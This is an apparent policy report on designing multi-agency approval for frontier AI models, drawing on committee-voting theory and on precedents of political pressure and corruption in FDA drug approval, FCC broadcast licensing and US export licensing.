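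The saving equals the bribe multiplied by the chance that both regulators find proof, so the government saves nothing if the regulators could never find the same thing. Having one agency test only for cyberattacks and another only for biological weapons would therefore lose this benefit. This conflicts with the lesson about shared mistakes, because testers who use the same methods catch each other's lies but also repeat each other's errors. One way to get some overlap and some independence is to give every approver the same evidence from the developer and let each run its own tests as well.

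Laffont's assumptions limit how far the result applies to a hostile certifier. His regulators can hide evidence but can't invent it, and he rules out extortion, in which a regulator threatens a firm with a false report. The model therefore applies to wrongful approval but hardly to wrongful refusal. It also relies on an honest government to set the regulators' rewards, and nobody could do that job if the government itself acted in bad faith.

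Such arguments assume that the separated regulators will not collude with each other, which Laffont himself calls a "major weakness". If they can coordinate their offers to the firm, the cost of keeping them honest goes back to what it was with one regulator. He suggests that a government can make coordination harder by controlling what each regulator knows, and he warns that regulators who supervise each other can easily trade favours. *Separation of powers and development* (Laffont and Meleu, 2001) concludes that splitting powers is worth most where corruption is worst, but that the conditions that make it valuable also make it more expensive to put in place.

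Splitting approval among several officials can make extortion worse, because each official who can block a permit may demand a payment without caring how much the others take. Laffont attributes this argument to Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny and thinks it is misleading because it ignores how a government would adjust the regulators' rewards. His reply is sound for an honest government, but it doesn't help a developer facing three officials who each want a concession.

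### Free-riding, cost and delay

Sah and Stiglitz assume that members are equally accurate whatever the size of the committee. They acknowledge that accuracy may depend on how much people spend on gathering information, and an approver who knows that two others are checking the same model has a reason to spend less. In the worked example, requiring approval from two of three independent approvers still works better than relying on a single certifier until each approver's honest error rate rises from 5 percent to about 15 percent.

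Copying is worse than laziness. If two approvers repeat the other's decision, the committee is back at 24 percent, and everyone who signed can now blame someone else. Requiring each approver to record a finding, with reasons, before seeing the others' would remove the easiest way to copy.

More approvers also cost more, and the government's own testers at CAISI already work on a small budget. Sah and Stiglitz point out that the cost depends on whether approvers work in sequence or at the same time. If they review a model one after another and stop at the first refusal, a three-step process needs an average of 2.3 reviews for a safe model and 1.3 for a dangerous one, using the example's numbers. A committee that reviews simultaneously always needs three.

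Sequential review is cheaper but slower. Three 30-day reviews would take 90 days one after another, but only about 30 if they ran at the same time. If only two of the three agencies must approve, simultaneous review also prevents a single agency from blocking a model by delaying, because the developer can release it as soon as the second approval arrives. If all three must approve, any of them can block the model by doing nothing.

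### When one harm is worse than the other

The two-of-three rule looks best partly because the example has treated both harms as equally bad and equally frequent. Sah and Stiglitz combine these factors in one ratio:

$$\beta=\frac{\text{share of dangerous models}\times\text{harm of approving one}}{\text{share of safe models}\times\text{harm of refusing one}}$$

Majority rule is best when β is 1 and approvers are equally prone to both kinds of error. As β rises, the best rule gets stricter. Laffont concludes from a two-person version of the model that requiring every approval suits questions that can threaten society, such as public health or security. Many people would include frontier AI among them.

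In the worked example with three independent approvers, requiring all three to approve is better than requiring two only when β is above 0.76 ÷ 0.24, or about 3.2. If one model in ten is dangerous, this means a wrongful approval must do more than 28.5 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That is easy to believe of a model that could help someone start a pandemic, especially if the developer publishes its weights and nobody can recall it, but harder to believe of one that is slightly better than its rivals at finding software flaws. A law could reasonably set different sign-off rules for the two. If all three approvers answer to the same office, the threshold rises to 171 times, because extra signatures stop hardly any more dangerous models, while each added approver may mistakenly refuse a safe one.

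Choosing the right threshold can matter more than modelling correlated errors. In Li and Hai's tests, fitting the threshold to the costs produced about 82 percent of the improvement over simple majority voting, and allowing for correlated errors produced the other 18 percent. They took their voters as given, but a legislature can also choose who votes, and in the worked example that choice makes the larger difference.

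Nobody has a reliable figure for β. A refusal made to punish a critic does more harm than the lost sales, because other developers would see it and keep quiet. The harm of a wrongful approval is at least as uncertain. If one model in ten is dangerous and the approvers are independent, requiring two of three approvals remains the best rule whenever a wrongful approval is between about 3 and 28 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. That range is wide enough to make two of three a sensible starting point for models whose release the government can still reverse.

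## What does drug approval show about political pressure and corruption?

Under its sign-off rules, the FDA is a single certifier with many advisers. Once a company has finished its trials, specialist offices in the agency's drug centre review the data and write down their conclusions. The centre can also ask a committee of outside experts to vote. The directors of the reviewing offices normally make the decision, which the head of the centre can change. Legally, though, the power to approve belongs to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, a member of the president's cabinet. Secretaries have delegated it to the FDA commissioner, and commissioners have delegated most routine decisions to the centre, but officials at both levels have taken that power back.

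### Plan B, 2001 to 2009

Plan B is an emergency contraceptive that works best within 24 hours of sex. The FDA approved it as a prescription drug in 1999. In February 2001 a medical association and 65 other organisations petitioned the agency to let women and girls of any age buy it without a prescription, and the manufacturer filed its own application in April 2003. The legal question was only whether people could use the drug safely and effectively without a doctor's supervision.

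In *Tummino v. Torti* (2009), Judge Edward Korman reconstructed what happened next from staff memos and sworn testimony. The commissioner's office began by changing the expert committee. Reviewing offices normally proposed new members and sent the names up for clearance, but this time the commissioner's office proposed them. Sandra Kweder, a senior official in the drug centre, testified that many of the candidates were "very active in the Right to Life antiabortion world". The move failed, and in December 2003 the committee voted 23 to 4 for sale without any age limit.

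A few weeks later, while the reviewers were still gathering data on adolescents, Steven Galson, the centre's acting head, told them that the commissioner's office had decided to refuse approval. Kweder testified that the acting deputy commissioner, Janet Woodcock, had told her the White House was involved and that some of its constituents would be very unhappy with over-the-counter sales. Galson signed the refusal in May 2004. A colleague testified that Galson had doubted he would keep his job if he didn't sign.

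The official reason was a shortage of data on young girls. The main study had 22 participants aged 16 or younger and 518 older ones, and Galson thought teenagers' judgement changed too quickly for the older group's results to apply to the younger one. His worry had some basis, but the FDA had told the manufacturer in 2002 that it could extrapolate from adults, as the agency did for other contraceptives. The reviewers also had other studies of more than 1,000 girls aged 16 or younger.

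Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), compared the refusal with the FDA's other over-the-counter decisions from 1994 to 2004. Advisory committees had reviewed 23 of those applications, and Plan B was the only one the FDA turned down after a committee recommended it. The GAO called the process "unusual" in *Food and Drug Administration* (2005). The directors who would normally have signed the refusal letter disagreed with it and did not sign, and Galson's reasoning was new to the agency. Galson told the auditors that he had been "90 percent sure" in January but made up his mind only in May. The FDA disputed the findings, according to *FDA Disagrees With GAO's "Unusual" Findings Regarding Plan B Decision* (The Tan Sheet, 2005).

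The manufacturer then asked to sell the drug over the counter only to buyers aged 16 and over. By January 2005 Galson was ready to approve it for buyers aged 17 and over, but the acting commissioner, Lester Crawford, took the decision away from him. For seven months nobody at the FDA appears to have worked on the application, and the agency missed the 180-day statutory deadline without consequence.

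Political pressure had helped cause the delay, and pressure from two senators did more than the deadline to end it. Hillary Clinton and Patty Murray blocked Crawford's confirmation as permanent commissioner until the health secretary promised a decision by September 1, 2005. The Senate confirmed Crawford in July, but in August he postponed the decision to ask the public whether the agency needed a new regulation first. The head of the FDA's women's health office resigned in protest. After 47,000 comments and eleven months, the FDA concluded that it didn't need one. The day before the next nominee's confirmation hearing, it announced that it could approve sales to women 18 and over.

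Korman ruled in March 2009 that the FDA had acted in bad faith. Under the precedents he applied, political pressure makes an agency's decision unlawful if the pressure was meant to make the agency consider factors that the statute excludes, and succeeded. This is true even if the agency also had legitimate reasons. Some of the evidence was second-hand, because Kweder was repeating what Woodcock had told her, and the FDA had withheld documents under a legal privilege for internal deliberations. But several senior officials gave matching accounts under oath, and the government offered nothing to rebut them.

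### Plan B after a change of president

Korman ordered the FDA to let 17-year-olds buy the drug without a prescription. The agency had argued that pharmacists could enforce an age limit of 18 but not one of 17, which he said "lacks all credibility". He sent the question of access for younger girls back to the FDA, partly because he thought he could trust the new leaders a new president had nominated.

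The FDA took almost three years to answer. In December 2011 Commissioner Margaret Hamburg and her scientists agreed to approve a one-pill version for all ages, but Secretary Kathleen Sebelius ordered her to refuse. Sebelius wrote that the studies lacked data on the youngest girls who could become pregnant, some as young as 11. President Obama backed Sebelius. Five days later the FDA also rejected the original petition.

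In the second ruling, *Tummino v. Hamburg* (2013), Korman called Sebelius's motive "obviously political". He had less evidence of motive than in 2009, since he had no testimony from Sebelius and relied on press accounts of election-year worries and on the weakness of her reasons. The FDA had told the manufacturer that it need not enrol a minimum number of girls aged 11 to 13, so Sebelius was refusing the drug for lack of data that her own department had waived. Concern about 11-year-olds also could not explain why she refused it for 16-year-olds. Korman ordered the FDA to lift all the restrictions within thirty days, more than twelve years after the petition.

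The obstruction began under George W. Bush and continued under Barack Obama, so replacing the officials did not end it. Under both presidents, the FDA's scientists supported approval, but a single superior could overrule them.

### Bribery in generic drug approvals

Generic drugs are copies of existing medicines, and reforms in 1984 made it easier to get them approved. Several companies may apply to copy the same medicine, so the first to win approval has an advantage. Mylan, a generic drug manufacturer, claimed that from 1985 the FDA's generic drugs staff treated it with "open animosity".

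The FDA would not investigate such complaints without proof, according to Lachman Consultants' *With John Dingell's Departure from Congress Maybe It Is Time to Reflect* (2014). One company therefore hired a private investigator, who took an official's rubbish on collection night, searched it and put it back. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet identified the company as Mylan. In June 1988, Mylan brought a House subcommittee chaired by John Dingell photographs and documents suggesting that Charles Chang, an FDA official, was accepting valuable gifts from rival firms.

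That evidence led the health department's inspector general and a Baltimore grand jury to investigate. Prosecutors brought the first charges in April 1989, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation* (1989). By July three reviewers had pleaded guilty or faced charges, and investigators had implicated seven of the generic division's 30 chemists and consumer information officers, according to Pink Sheet's *Generic Drug Probe Includes Two More FDAers Being Investigated by US Attorney*. Frank Young, the FDA commissioner, partly blamed companies that had pressured his reviewers (*Drug Bureau Chief Defends FDA on Payoffs*, The Christian Science Monitor, 1989).

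Bribery probably harmed patients as well as honest competitors, though the evidence for this is indirect. The FDA investigated twelve generic manufacturers, several of them already implicated in bribery or fraud, and found problems at ten, including sloppy records and departures from production specifications (Los Angeles Times, *Only 2 of 12 Generic Drug Makers Found Free of Problems*). Since the FDA chose firms it already suspected, the figure doesn't describe the whole industry. It also doesn't show that a bribed reviewer missed any particular fault.

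Congress responded with the *Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992*, which cited "significant corruption" in generic approvals. The act introduced debarment, which shuts companies and individuals convicted of certain crimes out of the approval process. The Minority Staff of the Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations later reviewed how the FDA used this power and explained that debarment is mandatory or discretionary depending largely on whether the crime concerned a generic application.

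Tying debarment to a conviction is a sensible precaution, because an official who wanted to debar a critic would first need the cooperation of a prosecutor and a criminal court. But the law targets people who corrupt the process for gain. Nobody took a bribe over Plan B, so debarment would not have applied to anyone involved.

### The Tidmarsh case

George Tidmarsh, a drug industry veteran, became head of the FDA's drug centre in July 2025. At the end of September he wrote on LinkedIn that Lupkynis, which the FDA had approved in 2021 for a kidney disease caused by lupus, had "significant toxicity" and no proven benefit to patients. Shares in its maker, Aurinia Pharmaceuticals, fell sharply. Bloomberg Law's *Aurinia Sinks After FDA Official Questions Its Drug in Post* (2025) reports that he deleted the post and said it reflected "my own personal views".

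Aurinia sued Tidmarsh on November 2, the day he resigned. The company accuses him of making false claims about the drug because of a "longstanding personal vendetta" against its board chair, as Berg reported in *FDA Official Quits As Aurinia Sues Over 'Personal Vendetta'* (2025). The suit also alleges that he solicited a bribe, according to TheFly's *FDA official resigns, sued by Aurinia Pharmaceuticals, WSJ reports*. The case is in federal court in Maryland, and Law360's page on *Aurinia Pharmaceuticals Inc. et al v. Tidmarsh* listed no ruling as of June 2026, so these are still allegations.

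If the head of the drug centre honestly thought that an earlier approval was a mistake, he could have asked his staff to reopen the file, which would have given Aurinia a chance to answer. The post gave it no such chance, and there was nothing to appeal because the FDA had made no decision. Aurinia sued Tidmarsh himself. Developers who get a threatening phone call from an official are in much the same position, except that Aurinia had the words in writing.

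According to Stocktwits, a social network for investors, Tidmarsh claimed as he left that a new FDA approval programme had "injected politics" into drug review and displaced decisions based on science. If that is true, FDA leaders were repeating the fault of the Plan B years. But he was under accusation himself when he left, and a second-hand report is weak evidence.

### Who exposed the abuse, and how long correction took

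| Case | Who exposed it | Main evidence | Time to a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B refusal, 2004 | Campaigners who sued, and GAO | Staff reviews and sworn testimony | Almost five years, and then only for 17-year-olds |
| Plan B refusal, 2011 | Campaigners, in the same litigation | The Secretary's memo, compared with the FDA's own reviews | Sixteen months |
| Generic drug bribery | Mylan, a competitor | Detectives' photographs and documents | About four years from Mylan's first complaints of hostility to the first charges |
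| Tidmarsh's post | Aurinia | The post itself | Five weeks until he resigned, with no known ruling on the lawsuit |

In every case, an outsider with a stake in the result did most of the investigating. The health department's inspector general investigated the bribery only after Mylan had produced its evidence. People harmed by wrongful approvals would rarely be able to afford a detective.

In the Plan B dispute, reviewers wrote signed opinions before and after their superiors decided, and a judge could use them to see how far the official reasons had drifted from the science. In the generic drugs division, reviewers took money. A rule that shielded career staff from their political superiors would have helped in the Plan B dispute but might have protected Chang, so staff reviews are useful against political pressure only if someone else can check the staff.

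They also need experienced people to write them. When Tidmarsh resigned, the drug centre had already lost many of its senior leaders that year to dismissals, resignations and retirements, according to BioWorld.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

GAO had ten years of similar decisions to compare with the Plan B decision, so it could show that Plan B was an outlier. An AI certifier would have made few decisions, about products that differ more from one another. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug's molecule stays the same, so data from thousands of patients all concern the same thing. A developer can retrain an AI model after release or connect it to new tools, and either change may alter its risks. Regulators have no settled way to decide when a changed model counts as a new product. A certifier friendly to the developer could therefore pass off a major change as a minor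 update, and a hostile one could demand a full review of a trivial fix.

In drug approval, an unfamiliar reason for refusal is a warning sign, and GAO treated it as one. But an honest AI certifier will often need unfamiliar reasons. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, with the stress tests banks underwent before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices because their designers had not imagined one. An AI certifier that raises a concern no one has tested before may therefore be inventing an excuse or doing its job well.

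Drug trials also have outside witnesses, because companies must register a drug before they test it on people in the United States, and hospitals, funding bodies and statisticians all take part. The Plan B petitioners, for example, could attach sworn statements from doctors who had run the main studies. AI developers often keep the details of their models and tests to themselves, so fewer independent experts could contradict a certifier that misdescribed the results. Fewer officials could do so either. Carpenter and Ezell put the number of US government bank examiners at over 60,000 in 2022, far more than CAISI could afford to employ.

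Refusing approval also gives less protection against a dangerous model than against a dangerous drug. A refused drug mostly goes unused, but thieves can copy a model that was never released. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether regulators should require approval earlier, for large training runs or for the data centres that host them. Earlier approval would protect better against dangerous models, but it would also give a hostile certifier more chances to delay a critic's work, at stages when the critic has no finished product to show a court.

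Litigation as long as the Plan B case would do even more damage in AI. The drug changed little in twelve years, so women could still benefit from the 2013 ruling, although the original two-pill brand had left the market by then. If an AI developer won its case after twelve years, or even five, it could release its model, but nobody would want it by then.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval regulation could work for AI. They think regulators might detect unreported development through the enormous computing power that frontier models need, and that testing methods may improve. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable and argues for "earnest consideration" of an approval regime for frontier AI, but it recommends several preparatory steps that governments should seriously pursue first. The US government skipped such preparation when it acted against Anthropic in June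 2026.

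## What does broadcast licensing show about punishing critics?

Broadcasters routinely anger governments by what they say in public, which drug companies seldom do, and they cannot operate without a government licence. This makes broadcasting the closest precedent for a certifier that wants to punish a critic. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses television and radio stations under the standard of "public interest, convenience, and necessity", which Congress has never defined. Mandatory certification would put an AI developer in a similar position.

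A developer would have less protection than a broadcast station. A station's licence stays in force while the FCC considers renewing it and throughout any appeal, as the FCC pointed out in *Defendants’ Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026). A developer would have no such protection while it waited for a new model's certificate. It would also need a decision for every release, whereas stations normally face renewal only every eight years.

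### Section 326, Nixon and the 1996 reform

Section 326 of the Communications Act of 1934 (*Censorship*, 2022) denies the FCC "the power of censorship" and forbids any regulation or condition that interferes with free speech on the air. But the Supreme Court held in 1943, and again in 1969, that refusing a licence on public-interest grounds does not violate free speech. An FCC official therefore cannot order a station to drop a presenter, but can ask whether the station serves the public interest.

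Ray ran the FCC's complaints division for seventeen years and searched the agency's history for a pattern in its licensing and disciplinary decisions. In *FCC The Ups and Downs of Radio TV Regulation* (1990), he described a political pattern under both Republican and Democratic administrations.

In September 1972, while the *Washington Post* was investigating the Watergate break-in, President Nixon told two aides that the paper would have "damnable, damnable problems" and noted that it owned a television station whose licence was due for renewal. At that time a rival could apply for a station's licence when it expired, and the FCC would compare the applicants. The threat was credible because in 1969 the FCC had taken a Boston channel from a newspaper company and given it to a competitor.

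Within about four months of Nixon's remark, rivals had filed three challenges to the *Post*'s station in Jacksonville and one to its station in Miami. Some of the challengers had ties to Nixon. The White House tape shows what he wanted, but not that his staff organised the challenges. Katharine Graham, the *Post*'s publisher, wrote in her memoir *Personal History* (1997) that defending the licences took two and a half years and cost well over a million dollars. The *Post* kept both licences, but Graham thought the challenges did more damage than any other threat the company faced during Watergate.

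Congress closed this route in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The FCC must now renew a station's licence if, during the expiring term, the station served the public interest, committed no serious violations, and committed no lesser violations that together form a pattern of abuse. The FCC may not consider whether someone else would make a better licensee. These rules limit the grounds for refusal, but they keep the "public interest" condition. Congress also left the FCC in charge of investigations and timetables, which turned out to matter more.

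### The FCC and ABC

Donald Trump began demanding that ABC lose its licences after the network's moderators fact-checked him in a September 2024 presidential debate. ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) gives its account of what followed. On January 16, 2025, days before Trump took office, FCC staff dismissed complaints about election coverage by stations belonging to ABC, CBS and NBC, along with a petition against a Fox station's licence renewal. Six days later, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC revived those complaints but not the Fox petition. The FCC denies favouritism. The Fox petition did differ from the complaints in relying mainly on defamation claims against Fox News.

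In March 2025 Carr opened an investigation into whether the diversity programmes of Disney, ABC's owner, discriminated unlawfully. That September the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel criticised how Trump and his supporters had reacted to the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said on a podcast that companies could "do this the easy way or the hard way", and that they could act on Kimmel or there would be more work for the FCC. ABC suspended the show within hours and lifted the suspension five days later.

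On April 23, 2026, Kimmel joked that the First Lady had the glow of an "expectant widow". Two days later there was a shooting at the White House Correspondents' Dinner, and on April 27 Trump demanded that ABC fire Kimmel. The next day the FCC told all eight stations that ABC owns to apply for renewal within 30 days, although their licences were not due to expire until between December 2028 and August 2031. Until that week, the FCC had not called in a licence early for more than half a century.

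The chief of the FCC's Video Division signed the three-paragraph *Order* (2026), so the commissioners did not have to vote on it. A multi-member commission is meant partly to prevent a single appointee from deciding alone. Three of the FCC's five seats are filled, and Anna Gomez, the only Democrat, could protest the order but not vote against it. A sign-off rule does little good if it covers only final decisions and the harm comes earlier.

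### The commission's justification

The FCC told the court that it demanded early licence renewal applications because Disney was not cooperating with the discrimination investigation. That investigation began months before Carr said anything about Kimmel, and courts have long accepted intentional job discrimination as a reason to refuse renewal. FCC staff thought Disney's April 21 answers were badly deficient. An old rule lets the FCC demand an early application when it considers one "essential to the proper conduct of" an investigation, and a renewal proceeding can lead to a hearing with evidence. Carr had suggested early reviews in March, and the FCC had sent a similar order to another broadcaster, Bridge News, the day before it wrote to ABC. Carr said he had not decided whether to renew.

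Some of this is persuasive, but the dates help the FCC less than it suggests. The investigation began before Carr's remarks about Kimmel but after Trump first demanded that ABC lose its licences. FCC staff sent Disney their eleven-page list of deficiencies on May 15, seventeen days after the order. The Pentagon's memo on Anthropic likewise came after officials had announced the punishment.

The FCC also widened the review beyond hiring, saying in its order that it would check whether ABC had met its public-interest obligations "more broadly". In July, ABC chose not to show a presidential address live on its main network, and Carr said this choice would count in the review. The choice has no bearing on whether ABC discriminates against job applicants, so Carr's decision to count it is the strongest evidence that the stated reason for the review was a pretext, or at least had become one.

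The public could also add complaints. After the review began, a coalition of conservative groups asked the FCC to refuse renewal because of ABC's alleged bias, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. An investigation that officials had justified by hiring practices thus became a way to complain about programmes.

On November 25, 2026, Judge Loren AliKhan issued a preliminary injunction blocking the review. She wrote, "This is not a close case," as Commander reported in *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (2026). She counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences, and found that Disney had responded to every query in the diversity investigation, according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026).

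An FCC spokesperson called the ruling "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law" and said the agency expected to win in full. For now the stations keep their licences and the review is on hold. AliKhan found only that ABC was likely to prove retaliation, so the question of motive is still open. She relied heavily on public statements by Trump and Carr, so a chairman who had kept quiet would have been much harder to stop.

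### Punishment without a decision

The FCC had argued that no district court could hear the case. Congress sends challenges to final FCC orders to the courts of appeals, and the FCC had issued no final order. The licences were still in force, so in its view ABC had suffered at most "minimal and self-inflicted" effects on its speech. Carr said that Disney had sued "at the wrong time in the wrong court" (Hearn, 2026, *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’*). The FCC's lawyers added that ABC could ask an appeals court to order a decision if the agency dragged out the review. AliKhan rejected the argument because a premature review that officials start in retaliation is itself unlawful, whatever the outcome.

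Her reasoning matters because a review like this might never have produced a decision. ABC says the Communications Act forbids the FCC to renew a licence more than thirty days before it expires. If that is right, the FCC could not have renewed the licence of ABC's Philadelphia station until July 2031, even if the station had a perfect record. Until then the FCC could only hold a hearing, refuse renewal or keep the file open. The FCC told the court it would grant the applications if the stations met the criteria, but a station that has to wait five years for renewal is under pressure the whole time.

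Early renewal also shifts the burden of proof. To revoke a licence mid-term, the FCC must prove its case, whereas at a renewal hearing the station must show that it deserves to keep its licence. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, argued in a filing to the FCC that the agency was using early renewal to get around the safeguards on revocation. An AI certifier could do the same by ordering a new review of a model it had already approved, instead of withdrawing the certificate and defending that decision.

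Mergers give a regulator even more leverage, since the companies want quick approval and will offer concessions to get it. In July 2025 the FCC approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, the owner of CBS, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias. Three weeks earlier Paramount had paid $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over a CBS interview. When the buyer volunteers a condition, neither side has reason to challenge it in court.

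The examples below come from ABC's complaint, apart from the first.

| Lever | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Merger approval | Nexstar, a station owner that needed FCC approval for a $6.2 billion deal | It dropped Kimmel's show from its ABC stations after Carr's podcast remarks, and denied that the FCC had influenced it |
| Investigation | KCBS, a California radio station that had reported on immigration agents' whereabouts | It demoted an anchor and cut back political programming |
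| Revived complaint | ABC's Philadelphia station, over the 2024 debate | The complaint was still open in August 2026 |
| Inquiry into equal airtime for candidates | *The View*, an ABC talk show that had interviewed a Democratic Senate candidate | It had no candidates on between February and August 2026 |
| Early renewal | ABC's eight stations | ABC streamed the July address online, which it would not normally have done |

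ABC had a legal interest in describing itself as intimidated, because it needed to show harm to win an injunction. Still, the demands it describes were considerable. By August it had answered more than 600 requests across two investigations and handed over more than 13,000 pages. FCC staff had asked for *The View*'s internal messages about candidates and for a record of its hosts' political donations.

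Disney's concessions did little to protect it. In December 2024 it agreed to pay $16 million, including legal fees, to settle Trump's lawsuit against ABC News, and nine months later it suspended Kimmel, but it still received the early renewal order. A regulator that never has to issue a decision can avoid saying what would satisfy it.

### Where persuasion becomes coercion

Officials may criticise companies and ask them to change. The Supreme Court explained when such pressure becomes unlawful in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, was investigating insurance sold to members of the NRA, a gun-rights group. Some of the policies broke state law. The NRA alleged that she told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would overlook other violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. She also published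 letters urging insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to the NRA.

The Court held unanimously that, if the allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. She could condemn the NRA and enforce insurance law, but she could not threaten to use her enforcement powers to suppress its speech. The justices considered her choice of words, whether she had authority over the people she was addressing, whether they took her words as a threat, and whether she had mentioned consequences. A threat can break the law even if the official never carries it out, and the target's own violations don't excuse it.

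Carr's podcast remark looks like coercion under all of those factors. But ABC did not sue in 2025, and the court's later ruling concerned the licence review. The insurers in the *Vullo* case had settled with the regulator, and the NRA, whose speech was at stake, brought the suit. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from paying damages because earlier cases had not clearly established that her conduct was unlawful.

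The rule in *Vullo* would cover only some threats to AI developers. White House offices cited the model's capability when they asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. To win under *Vullo*, OpenAI would have had to show that officials were trying to suppress speech, and nothing public suggests that they were. A company would have a much better case if officials had threatened it over its model's answers about the president, although courts have not settled how far a model's output counts as its developer's speech.

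### RCTV and Klubrádió

Venezuela's government went further and took a critic off the air. Radio Caracas Televisión (RCTV) had broadcast since 1953 and opposed President Hugo Chávez. In December 2006 Chávez announced in a speech to the armed forces that the state would not renew RCTV's concession, which expired the following May. The government said it needed the frequency for a public-service channel. Venevisión, another private broadcaster whose concession expired on the same day, had softened its coverage of the government and received a renewal.

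In *Granier v. Venezuela* (2015), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted that no broadcaster has a right to automatic renewal and that adding a public channel can be a legitimate aim. But it found that the government's real purpose in refusing renewal was to silence a critic. The judges relied on years of official threats against critical broadcasters, the different treatment of Venevisión, and evidence that the government had decided well before the formal process ended.

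The court ordered Venezuela to return the frequency and the transmission equipment it had seized, and then hold an open competition for the channel. Later in 2015, Venezuela's supreme court declared the judgment unenforceable. RCTV had won its case eight years after the shutdown but got back neither its channel nor its equipment.

The Hungarian talk station Klubrádió lost its frequency through a rule that left less to interpretation. The station criticised Viktor Orbán's government, and Orbán's party had chosen every member of the Media Council. After a disputed tender in 2011, Klubrádió operated on temporary 60-day licences and won a longer one only after repeated court battles. In September 2020 the council refused to extend that licence because the station had broken rules on reporting its programme quotas, such as its share of Hungarian music. The council said Hungarian law required it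 to refuse when a station had repeatedly broken the rules.

Hungary's media law treated small reporting failures as grounds for closing a station, so a hostile regulator only had to apply the law and did not need a vague standard. The American standard of 1996 is better in this respect because it requires a serious violation or a pattern of abuse. An AI statute that made every late filing a reason to withdraw a certificate would give a bad-faith certifier the same power as the Hungarian regulator, however precise its wording.

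Klubrádió went off the air in February 2021 and moved online. It was the last applicant left in the tender for its old frequency, but Hungary's media council ruled its bid invalid. The European Commission took Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice in 2022. In July 2025 an advocate general concluded, in an opinion that does not bind the judges, that Hungary had broken EU law. By then Klubrádió had been without a frequency for more than four years. The court can declare a refusal unlawful and later fine a government that ignores the ruling, but it cannot assign a frequency. A satellite channel can look for a licence in another country, as Poland's TVN24 did in the Netherlands, but a radio station in Budapest needs a frequency from the Hungarian regulator.

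## What does export licensing show about requiring several agencies to agree?

American export controls restrict the goods, software and technical knowledge that companies may send abroad. Many of the controls cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as advanced computer chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use.

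Three other departments may review each licence application, so export licensing is an existing example of multi-agency sign-off. The rules provide for deadlines, written reasons, votes and appeals. But in 2025 and 2026, the administration made its best-known AI export decisions largely outside that process.

### The path of a licence application

*Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995), usually called Executive Order 12981, set the steps and deadlines that still apply, with some amendments, to reviewing license applications. The Commerce Department has nine days to check an application, ask the exporter for anything missing and send the application to the other departments. State, Defense and Energy then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that wants a denial must give its reasons and cite the law behind them. The order treats a department that misses the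 deadline as having no objection.

When the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee. The Commerce Secretary appoints its chair, who considers the members' recommendations and decides alone. The members do not normally vote, but any department that disagrees with the decision can appeal.

| Step | Who decides | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First check and referral | Commerce | 9 |
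| Recommendations | State, Defense and Energy, separately | 30 |
| Operating Committee | The chair | 14 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide |
| President | The president | 5 to appeal, no limit to decide |

These periods add up to 90 days, the order's limit for resolving an application or sending it to the president. But the count pauses while the exporter supplies information, while officials check the foreign buyer, and while they consult other governments, so an application can take much longer without anyone breaking a rule. Exporters can't enforce the limit, because the order creates no right to court review and doesn't make approval automatic if Commerce does nothing.

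The other departments have less power than their number suggests. The chair can approve a licence even if State, Defense and Energy all recommend denial, and the approval stands unless one of them appeals within five days. Only an official in a post that requires Senate confirmation can sign the appeal, so a career analyst who objects needs a political appointee's support. The order gives the exporter no part in these appeals.

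Congress changed this slightly in 2018. Under the U.S. Code, the Operating Committee may now decide by majority vote on jet engine technology, commercial satellites and "emerging or foundational technology", which could include frontier AI. Congress also told the president to review the whole process for settling disputes between departments. In January 2019 President Trump assigned the review to the Commerce Secretary, who chairs the highest committee under review, but told him to coordinate with the other departments.

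Licensing rules favour approval, because denials need reasons and an agency's silence counts as consent. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told a House committee that officials had "rubber-stamped" licences before the Trump administration, even those for sensitive technologies and blacklisted companies. Kessler runs BIS and was asking for more money while criticising his predecessors, and he gave no approval figures. Still, careless approval is the error one would expect from these rules.

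### Getting on and off the Entity List

The Entity List names foreign companies and other parties that Americans may not supply with certain items without a licence. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury controls the list. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a majority can add a company, which means three votes when four departments vote. Removing a company or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote, so any one department can block either.

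The invented figures from the earlier worked example show how lopsided this is. If each independent member is wrong 24 percent of the time, the chance that at least three of the four wrongly vote to list an innocent company is

$$4\times0.24^3\times0.76+0.24^4=0.045$$

The chance that at least one of them wrongly refuses to take it off again is

$$1-0.76^4=0.666$$

A wrongful listing is therefore unlikely, at 4.5 percent, but a wrongly listed company has only a one-in-three chance of getting off the list when it asks. Even this assumes the members look at the case afresh, and members who have already voted to list a company will probably be harder to persuade.

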